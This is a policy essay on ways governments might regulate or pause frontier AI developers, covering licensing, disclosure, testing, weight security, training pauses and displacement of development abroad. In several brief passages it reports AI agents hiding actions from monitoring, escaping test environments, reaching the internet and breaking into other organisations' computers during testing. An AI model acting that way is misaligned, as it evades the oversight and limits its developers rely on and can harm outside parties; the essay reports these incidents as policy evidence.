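A government can set rules for how a developer trains, tests and protects its models, instead of cutting off the developer's money. Such rules suit an industry with a few large companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected regulators to concentrate on the world's five to ten biggest companies, each doing a frontier training run only once or twice a year. Regulators would then have at most twenty runs a year to review, and complying would cost a developer a small fraction of what it spends on the run.

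Belfield also suggests that governments could make companies comply by allowing only developers that accept oversight to accumulate the chips a frontier run requires. Few companies could help a developer evade such a rule, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers. By comparison, each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

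His estimate of the workload is out of date, though. Anthropic released models in June, September and November 2026, and developers alter the models they already sell almost weekly. Five developers making one change a week would produce 260 new versions a year, too many for a small agency to test properly. The agency's workload therefore depends heavily on whether the rules apply to each model or to the company that makes it.

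### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares how American law regulates medicines and banks. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time. But a bank's safe product can quickly become risky if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier developer is more like a bank, because the safety of its models depends on continuous monitoring, security and good management.

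Some dangers don't come from any particular model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so poorly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Rules about models wouldn't cover either case. They also might not cover hundreds of small models working together, if each fell below the legal threshold.

A compute threshold can quickly become outdated, as California's 2024 bill SB 1047 shows. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it in September, the same month that OpenAI introduced o1 and the smaller o1-mini, which reason at length before answering. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Legislators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, the computing used to produce artificial training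 data, and any learning a model does after release. If they instead regulated models that showed dangerous behaviour, developers would have a reason not to look for it.

Regulating the uses of AI has other problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a proposed Texas law was so broad that a small business might have had to assess an algorithm's impact before advertising a job on social media. Users also can't detect or repair a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

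The two authors suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Anthropic spent almost six times that on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Most start-ups would never come close to the threshold. A developer might try to split its spending between several companies, but banking and labour regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. Splitting would also be obvious because there are so few candidates.

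A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies below the limit. As costs fall, a company could develop a capability that once cost $1 billion without ever coming under the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They warn that strictly limiting who may possess powerful models would endanger personal liberty, and they doubt it would work without close international coordination. They would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models.

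### Standards, registration and licences

The case for regulating frontier developers predates the dispute over thresholds. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty to register and report frontier development, and a way to enforce the standards. It argued that regulators should be involved from development onwards because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model are unreliable, and models can spread quickly.

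Companies could seek voluntary certification, an authority could punish violations, or the state could require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one. Under a licensing requirement, a developer has to satisfy officials before it acts, whereas an authority that can only punish has to discover the violation afterwards, when the damage may already be done.

Critics of licensing object that it protects established companies from competition. A compliance cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget but 40% of a $50 million one. The objection was more persuasive because employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the paper's authors, although the paper warned against overregulation that would stifle innovation.

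One reply is that a high spending threshold spares small companies. Another is that chip prices already exclude far more newcomers than paperwork would. Both replies are convincing for ordinary start-ups, but less so for a challenger about to cross the threshold, which would have to meet the requirements of a regulator that its established rivals may have helped to train.

A licence also gives officials something to withhold. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use by threatening to exclude it from government work. A government that could refuse permission to train would have a much stronger threat. Ball objects to a central regulator on both practical and political grounds, and would instead authorise several competing private certifiers. But his scheme is voluntary, so the most reckless developer could stay out.

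### What binds developers now

Developers already have legal duties in Europe and in some American states, though the penalties differ enormously:

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for models above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
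| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat violation |

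At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion, and California's $1 million fine would equal less than eight minutes of revenue. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But those powers concern the European market, so they would not stop an American developer from training a model in the United States and using it only inside the company.

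Illinois regulates particular uses of AI. For example, it bars employers from using AI that discriminates against workers and companies from offering therapy delivered by AI. These rules affect what customers do with a model more than how a developer trains it. The state laws may also face federal opposition, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

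Congress has not passed a comparable law for the whole country. In September 2026 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a developer that misled customers about its safeguards, but it has no general power to license training runs.

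The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June Trump ordered a scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before release if their developers agree, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In September he and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

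Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord leaves open the possibility that these measures will later become law.

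The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date. A company that misses a deadline may be embarrassed, but the accord provides no penalty.

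### Disclosure

The mildest thing a government can require is information. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and how they looked for them. Developers would also report major decisions between these regular reports. Under this arrangement, officials would not have to define what counts as a new model.

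Officials can check some of what a developer reports against other records. They could detect a very large understatement of its computing from its chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills. A report on a model's dangers is much harder to check without access to the model and the test results. The developer may also not understand what it has seen. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. An honest report in June could therefore have left out why the traffic mattered.

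Disclosure helps governments prepare for new dangers. If officials knew that a model could find flaws in widely used software, they could warn hospitals and power companies before the model's release. But a developer can describe a danger accurately and carry on regardless, as Anthropic did with the dangers in its share prospectus.

### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers can find problems that a developer has missed. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the testers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the testers had not verified the repairs.

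Testers at most laboratories can only give warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor with authority to halt work, granted first by contract and eventually by law. Belfield would build up to requiring a regulator's approval before a risky model is released. The regulator would approve the model only if independent tests showed it was acceptably safe, and could otherwise demand more tests, better safeguards or further training.

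A release gate would reduce the harm that customers could do with a new model, but it would do little about harm that begins inside the laboratory, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent, as when Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during testing. A law that required more testing would therefore need rules for isolating the test environment.

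### Protecting a model from theft

A model's parameters, or weights, are stored in a file that a thief can copy. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away many of its safeguards.

Belfield describes RAND's 2024 scale of five security levels. At the third level, a developer can probably stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, and at the fifth it should withstand the most capable states. He reported that no company had reached the third level at the time. He would make the requirements stricter as models improve, with help from intelligence agencies for the top two levels.

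Inspectors can verify much of a developer's security by reading access records, counting the people who can reach the parameters, and hiring experts to attempt a theft. A successful theft shows that the security is inadequate, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that a better-equipped thief would also fail. Developers would probably resist security requirements less than any other measure, since they also want to protect their most valuable property. Such requirements don't affect what a developer does with its own model, and they can't protect open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters.

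### Capping or pausing training

A government could also forbid training runs above a certain size, require approval for each one, or temporarily halt all frontier training. Belfield proposes that companies first be required to notify officials of planned runs. Later, a developer would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, and regulators might eventually have to approve the run, as they do with rocket launches and some biological experiments.

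To enforce a limit, officials need to detect secret runs. In one proposal Belfield describes, an auditor sends a coded challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that is busy with an unreported run may fail to reply in time. If a data centre secretly used 1% of its chips and the auditor challenged 300, the chance of picking at least one of the secret chips would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A training run on fifty thousand chips would occupy more than 1% of any site with fewer than five million chips, so it should be easy to detect if inspectors know where all the chips are. The test shows only that a chip is busy, so inspectors would still need the operator's records to learn what it is doing.

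A cap slows the arrival of new capabilities that depend on larger training runs. It leaves today's models in use, and developers can still get more out of them by giving them more computing time per task, adding better software tools or running many copies together.

### How quickly did OpenAI and Anthropic stop?

Developers showed in 2026 that they can stop training quickly when they want to. OpenAI paused part of its work in the summer after the attack on Hugging Face (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It paused training again for 11 days in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Anthropic described its own pause in a post at the end of August.

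| Developer | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet | Some resumed fairly quickly, the rest case by case |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
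| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |

OpenAI's monitoring system also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. So staff should be able to stop a dangerous process within about an hour, if the monitoring catches it and they obey the rule. The decision to slow a whole project can be nearly as fast. OpenAI concluded one night in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra, and announced this the next day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

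No government ordered any of these pauses. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. The pauses were also partial. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that the August measures did not cover all research, training or products. The pauses are good evidence that an order to stop would be technically easy to obey, but they show little about how a company would respond to an order it opposed.

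A short pause is also cheap by industry standards. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can resume from the latest one, so they lose time but little work. At $3 per chip per hour, leaving the fifty thousand chips in the imaginary run idle would cost about $50 million in rent for two weeks, or $1.3 billion for a year. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips to serve customers.

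The summer pause did not make OpenAI's research environments secure. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. The September incident followed 23 days later. During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the internet. OpenAI says it fixed those problems before it resumed training on 1 October. Two weeks is evidently long enough to find and repair some flaws, but too short to establish that none remain.

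### A joint or state-run project

The most drastic option is to take frontier training wholly or partly out of private control. Belfield proposes a partnership among the United States, its allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot project, receive more money if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries could follow.

Belfield's argument for a joint project rests partly on cost. If the trend he described in 2024 continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of powerful chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Few companies could afford that alone. A joint project could train its models at a small number of heavily guarded sites, and its members would have no commercial reason to race each other. Belfield also expects a joint project to be more legitimate and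 less prone to misuse than one led by a single state or large company.

Governments might take control of AI companies without buying them. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke consider full state ownership of American developers unlikely. They expect the government to gain control gradually through regulation, oversight and other pressure as AI becomes more important to national security.

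Officials inside a joint project could inspect training directly instead of relying on a company's reports. People outside it might learn less than they do now, because governments can classify what they know. A state that builds the models is also a poor judge of whether they are safe enough, especially if its armed forces want them. The project would remove competition between its members, but it would not improve understanding of the technology, and it would give great power to whoever ran it.

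### What would a year or two of delay achieve?

Amodei has claimed that a year or two of delay would greatly reduce the risk from advanced AI. Such a delay would be 26 to 52 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. Whether he is right depends on how much useful safety work people could finish in the extra time.

Suppose that a disaster will happen only if developers build a very powerful system before anyone knows how to control it, and that researchers have a constant chance s of solving the problem each year. A delay of t years then leaves a fraction (1 − s)ᵗ of the original risk. If s is 30%, a two-year delay leaves

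(1 − 0.3)² = 49%,

so it halves the risk. If s is 5%, it leaves 90%. Amodei's claim is therefore plausible for someone who thinks researchers are close to a solution, and much less so for someone who thinks they have hardly begun.

The delay could itself change s. A pause would free chips and staff for safety research, and OpenAI gave safety work priority when it moved its projects to more secure systems in August. But researchers learn a lot from the failures of new models, and they would have fewer to study. If rivals elsewhere kept training, they would also use up some of the time gained.

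A government can make sure the delay is used for certain kinds of work. It can require developers to improve their security, have hospitals and power companies repair their software, write the standards auditors need, and pay to train more auditors. These jobs are slow and expensive, but engineers and officials broadly know how to do them, and an inspector can check whether they are finished.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight, and nobody knows how to solve it for systems far more capable than people. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, has said the company does not yet have a plan for this. A government can order a factory to fit a filter because engineers already know how to build one. A law can force an AI company to hire alignment researchers and give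 them computing power, but it can't make them find a solution.

Legislators could instead forbid further training until a developer shows that its next system would be safe. That would turn a two-year delay into one of unknown length. Developers, investors and perhaps the armed forces would press officials harder each year to accept weaker evidence. Ball expects that researchers will never solve safety problems perfectly and will have to make progress piece by piece. If he is right, requiring proof would amount to a permanent ban, whereas each improvement made during a fixed delay would still lower the risk a little.

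Developers could spend a two-year pause buying chips and refining their methods, then start a much larger run as soon as the law allowed it. If their budgets for the largest run followed the earlier trend of growing 2.4 times a year, the first run after the pause would cost almost six times as much as the last one before it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers might have to avoid large jumps in capability between one model and the next. A government that paused training would need such a limit in place when it lifted the pause, or developers could make up much of the delayed progress in a single run.

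## Where would development move if these companies were held back?

A pause slows only the companies that have to observe it. Other companies could take on their customers, engineers and rented chips, and might continue much of the work. Displacement is this movement of development to other companies, countries or funders. How much occurs depends on what the government does. Scaring off investors would not stop Google from training models, and even a law covering every American developer would not restrict DeepSeek.

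### Companies that can pay for themselves

Google and Meta pay for AI largely from advertising profits, so they could continue if a government restricted only outside capital. Customers could switch to them almost immediately. Google's best model scored eight points below Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index in October, a gap many customers could accept.

Researchers and chips would move to other developers within months. In 2023, Microsoft offered Sam Altman and his colleagues jobs within days after OpenAI fired him. Chips could also move easily, because Anthropic rents many of them from rivals. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google could train Gemini on machines it had promised to Anthropic, and SpaceX could take back the Nvidia chips it rents out. Government pressure on these companies' funding could therefore shift computing power from one frontier developer to another without reducing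 the total.

Development would shift to Google faster than anywhere else, and at first on the largest scale, though progress might slow a little because Google would have fewer strong rivals. This shift is also the easiest for a government to prevent, because it can give orders to every developer above a certain size instead of putting pressure on their investors.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers already have staff, customers and support from their own government. In November, the best Chinese model scored 84% as high as Google's leading model on the SuperCLUE benchmark. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

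Chinese companies are limited mainly by their access to chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented them in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

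At the speed assumed earlier for a single chip, 750 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The imaginary frontier run would take them

1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) = 4 × 10⁸ seconds,

or almost 13 years. But they could repeat the run that produced DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. The limit therefore rules out renting enough chips for a frontier run while leaving room for experiments and smaller models.

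The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that operators must find out who owns their customers. Enforcement will depend on what those operators discover and admit. The rule doesn't cover chips made in China. Trump said on 20 November that China would make its own if America refused to sell, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That is a real drawback of the policy, though Chinese factories would need time to match the chips that Chinese developers now rent.

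China's government could also restrain its own developers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, thinks it may be better equipped than others to monitor many developers, because it has kept a registry of algorithms since 2021. A draft law that Chinese scholars circulated in 2023 would have required companies to get official permission before deploying certain kinds of model. But Beijing has little reason to hold its companies back while American ones are paused, unless it fears the technology itself or gets something in return.

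### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The talks of autumn 2026 don't yet offer such an exchange. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such warnings and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence".

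Before Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent widened the agenda slightly, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

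Neither government has publicly promised to slow training. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the warning channel to work, both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to share. The United States has no national law requiring such reports. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two governments can currently agree on.

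The channel could still make restraint a little easier. In Carlsmith's example, a government has good reason to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. Each side would learn something about the other's problems from warnings about accidents, but not how large a model the other was training.

### Could a developer move abroad?

A restrained American developer might look for a country with money and electricity to spare. Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia, whose funds already own shares in frontier developers, might welcome one. But the parts of a company differ greatly in how easily they travel:

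| What the developer needs | How easily it moves | What the US government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | A terabyte crosses a fast link in about 13 minutes | Require a licence to send them abroad |
| Staff | Some within months, though many would refuse to go | Restrict what they may share with foreigners |
| Customers | They can stay, if the service remains available | Bar American companies from buying |
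| Supply contracts | Poorly, since most of the suppliers are American | Order the suppliers to stop |
| Data centres | They can't move, and large new ones take years to build | Enforce American law at the existing sites |
| Chips | By ship or plane, often only with a licence | Refuse the licence |

Model parameters are the hardest part to hold back. The November rule formally repealed the Biden administration's unused export control on them. The government could still restrict particular models by sending their developer a letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. It had lifted those restrictions by early July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (2026).

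A developer that had its models' parameters but no chips could sell today's models for a while, but could not train the next one. According to National Law Review, a foreign-made chip covered by the American rules stays covered after somebody builds it into a foreign server. Since 2023 the most advanced chips have needed an American licence to reach the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The November rule adds Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts recipients whose headquarters are in the United States. A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose that exemption.

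Under the November rule, whether a licence is needed depends on who uses the chips, even after delivery. The rule currently applies only to companies from China and other restricted countries, but the Commerce Department could try to write a similar one against a developer that had fled. Trump has also said that he won't allow American companies to build data centres abroad, though he has not explained how he would stop them.

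A whole frontier developer would probably need several years to re-establish itself abroad, and could do so only if the US government allowed the export of the chips it needs. A group of its researchers could leave much sooner, but they might need about five years to catch up with the leading developers, as Anthropic's founders did. A developer may gain more from threatening to leave during negotiations than from leaving.

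### Models that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, people around the world download copies that no government can delete. Governments can still forbid companies from hosting these open-weight models or building products on them.

Many American companies want to keep using Chinese models. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong and cheap Chinese model, in July 2026, entrepreneurs and investors resisted efforts in Washington to ban Chinese models because they feared a ban would leave them dependent on Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Pro Rata* (2026). The two developers had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that makers of closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter supporting open-weight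 models. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, Axios reports.

How far behind are these models? Epoch AI has estimated the lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put it at four to eight months in December 2025. It also reported that the length of cyber task a model could complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. If a four-month lag holds for cyber tasks too, the best open-weight model could manage tasks

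2^(−4/8) ≈ 71%

as long as those the leader could manage. With a doubling time of four months, the figure would be 50%. The same lag in months therefore means a larger gap in ability when progress is fast.

These estimates compare models that people can use. Leading developers also have unreleased ones, so the gap inside the laboratories may be wider.

The followers' lag might not last if the leaders stopped. Suppose the leaders pause for two years and the followers are four months behind. At their present speed, the followers would catch up after four months and end the pause 20 months of progress ahead. At half that speed, they would catch up after eight months and end eight months ahead. Even at a sixth of their present speed, they would catch up just as the pause ended.

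If the leading companies were held back, their followers would probably close the gap within about a year and then advance more slowly than today's leaders do. Followers can copy methods that the leaders have shown to work, and they can train on answers from the leaders' models, a technique known as distillation. Both become less useful as followers approach the point where the leaders stopped. Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open-weight models, would also need more chips for larger training runs. But a pause would bring the followers customers, and perhaps investors and staff. Some might also stop publishing their models' parameters once they had the best models to sell.

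### The falling cost of a given capability

A restraint that works against today's few developers may not work in two years, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Suppose the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of k each year and the price of computing stays the same. A run that costs C today will then cost C ÷ kᵗ after t years. For a run that costs $1 billion today:

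| Yearly fall in computing needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | $667 million | $444 million | $296 million |
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| Sixfold | $167 million | $28 million | $5 million |

A large university or a well-funded start-up could afford the training run at $111 million, and thousands of organisations could afford it at $5 million. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further.

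Nobody knows the rate precisely. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95% confidence interval was five to fourteen months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion parameters, and that 18 months later some models with 8 billion, or 225 times fewer, matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks. However, a small model that does well on benchmarks may still be worse at unfamiliar work, and developers often train small models with the help of larger ones.

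The rate also depends partly on the companies a government would restrain, because they employ many of the researchers who find these savings and have the chips to test ideas at full scale. If a pause stopped that work and the yearly improvement fell from threefold to 1.5-fold, the $1 billion run would still cost $444 million after two years.

A cap on the size of training runs could have the opposite effect. Developers that can't use more computing power have a strong reason to use it more efficiently, and Ball notes that American export controls already give Chinese researchers that reason. A government that wants to keep a capability expensive would therefore also have to slow efficiency research, which is much harder to detect than a large training run.

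### Training across scattered sites

Rules based on size depend on officials being able to find where a large training run happens, but developers are learning to split runs between sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes distributed training, which joins a few large clusters, from decentralised training, which pools computing power from many contributors.

Splitting a training run across sites is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model. Distance delays these exchanges, since data travels through fibre-optic cable at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and every connection along the way adds more delay. A technique called DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for a while before the sites combine their results, but it makes training less efficient.

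Large companies have gone furthest in splitting training across sites. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, and Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its sites by fibre, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a training run that would use ten gigawatts at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. It expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they split training this way.

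Training over the ordinary internet happens on a much smaller scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* estimated that the start-ups in this field had raised a total of about $145 million, less than the rent for the imaginary frontier run. One volunteer project has trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over ordinary internet connections. The blog Own Your Mind reports that the machines spent about 70 seconds exchanging data for every 20 minutes of computing. If the project used the same ratio of data to parameters as the imaginary trillion-parameter run, it needed about 190 times less computing than that run.

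Splitting a training run across sites weakens some rules more than others. Ball considers a rule that makes data centres identify any customer who uses enough computing to train a large model. A developer could stay below the limit at each site by dividing the run among three or four of them. The European and Californian thresholds count all the operations that go into a model, wherever they happen, so splitting a run does not avoid them, though it may help hide the run. The November export rule counts linked data centres together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this includes sites that share resources or balance their workloads as a unified whole, which would cover most ways of training one model in several places.

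Hiding a frontier run would also be hard. In early 2025, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that only about a dozen companies owned enough computing power for one, even counting all their sites. Officials could track those companies' chip purchases and ask cloud companies to compare their customer records. Their argument is weaker now because developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between chips than pre-training and so can be spread more widely. For the next few years, training spread across sites will probably do more to help large companies find enough electricity than to help small ones avoid the law.

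### Will the frontier stay with a few companies?

Caputo described early in 2025 how concentration might weaken. Developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, perhaps because they were running short of good data. If pre-training stopped producing better models, others would catch up with the leaders. The leaders would then need fewer chips, so newcomers could afford them, and researchers would leave to start their own companies. Large corporations invest billions in one developer because they can roughly predict what more computing will achieve. If progress came instead from unpredictable breakthroughs, investors would spread smaller sums over many companies, as venture capital firms usually do.

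A government that relied on investors' fear would have a harder time if development moved to many small companies. Each would depend more on outside money than Google or Anthropic does, so it would be easier to cut off its funding. But officials would have far more companies to watch, and closing one would achieve little.

Most of this had not happened by late 2026. Three companies still led both capability indices, chips were scarcer than ever, and by the end of June two developers had raised most of the year's American venture capital.

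The year's events fit another possibility Caputo described, in which developers return to scale in other forms. They can use more computing power for reinforcement learning, for letting a model reason longer, or for producing artificial training data, and large companies can afford more of each. The November export rule would also make little sense if chips no longer mattered.

Part of his argument has held up better. Many companies, especially in China, remain just behind the leaders even though they have far less money. The leaders still hold first place.

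Automated research could widen the gap again. If AI systems can do much of the work of improving AI, a company with more chips can run more of them and produce more new ideas. Caputo thought developers would aim for this because it would make innovation almost as predictable as scaling had been. Automated research would keep frontier development in a few companies that officials can identify. But it would also make a pause harder to check, since a developer could improve its methods on chips that it claimed to be using for something else.

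## How dependent is the government on the companies?

A government that restrains frontier developers may lose some of what it wants from them, such as economic growth, tax revenue, rising share prices and tools for its own agencies. The argument that restraint would be easy assumes the government wants to restrain them, and officials who fear those losses will want to less.

### Why officials care what investors think

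In the 1970s and 1980s several social scientists argued that elected governments have to keep investors content even when investors don't plan together, make threats or ask for anything. Charles Lindblom described the process in *The Market as Prison* (1982). A government announces a policy that business dislikes. Companies expect lower profits, so they hire and invest less. Unemployment rises, and voters blame the government. Officials learn to drop many reforms before proposing them.

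Fred Block's *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977) put more weight on officials' own interests. They need taxes to run the state and a healthy economy to stay in office, and both depend on business confidence. Block allowed that officials have less to lose by upsetting investors in a major war, when the state itself buys much of what companies make, and in a deep depression, when investors have already stopped investing.

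Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the theory with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They found that a government can tax profits heavily without reducing investment if it taxes only the profits that owners spend on themselves. Suppose an owner pays 30% on what she spends and nothing on what she invests. She can turn $100 of profit into $70 of spending now, or invest it, receive $110 next year and have $77 to spend. Waiting earns her 10%, as it would with no tax. But if the tax starts next year, she can spend the full $100 now or $77 later, so she stops investing. An established tax may therefore do little harm to investment, while the expectation of a new one reduces it.

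A limit on AI training is different because it is meant to reduce one kind of investment. The result about expectations still matters because investment could fall during a long public debate about a ban, and officials could lose political support as a result before anyone had agreed on a law.

The main criticism of the theory is that business often loses. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) describes how American companies lost a long series of fights over pollution, workplace safety and consumer protection from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Vogel thought business was politically weakest when the public took prosperity for granted and regained influence when people began to worry about the economy. If he is right, a boom is a good time to regulate AI, even though that is when officials have the most growth to lose.

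### Why a few companies can lobby well

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five developers $10 billion and save the public $17 billion. Each developer would lose $2 billion, while each of 340 million Americans would gain $50. A developer could spend $100 million to defeat the rule and still save $1.9 billion, but few people would even read the rule to gain $50.

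George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out newcomers. The small number of frontier developers therefore helps officials, who can easily find five companies, but it also makes it easy for those companies to agree on what to ask officials for.

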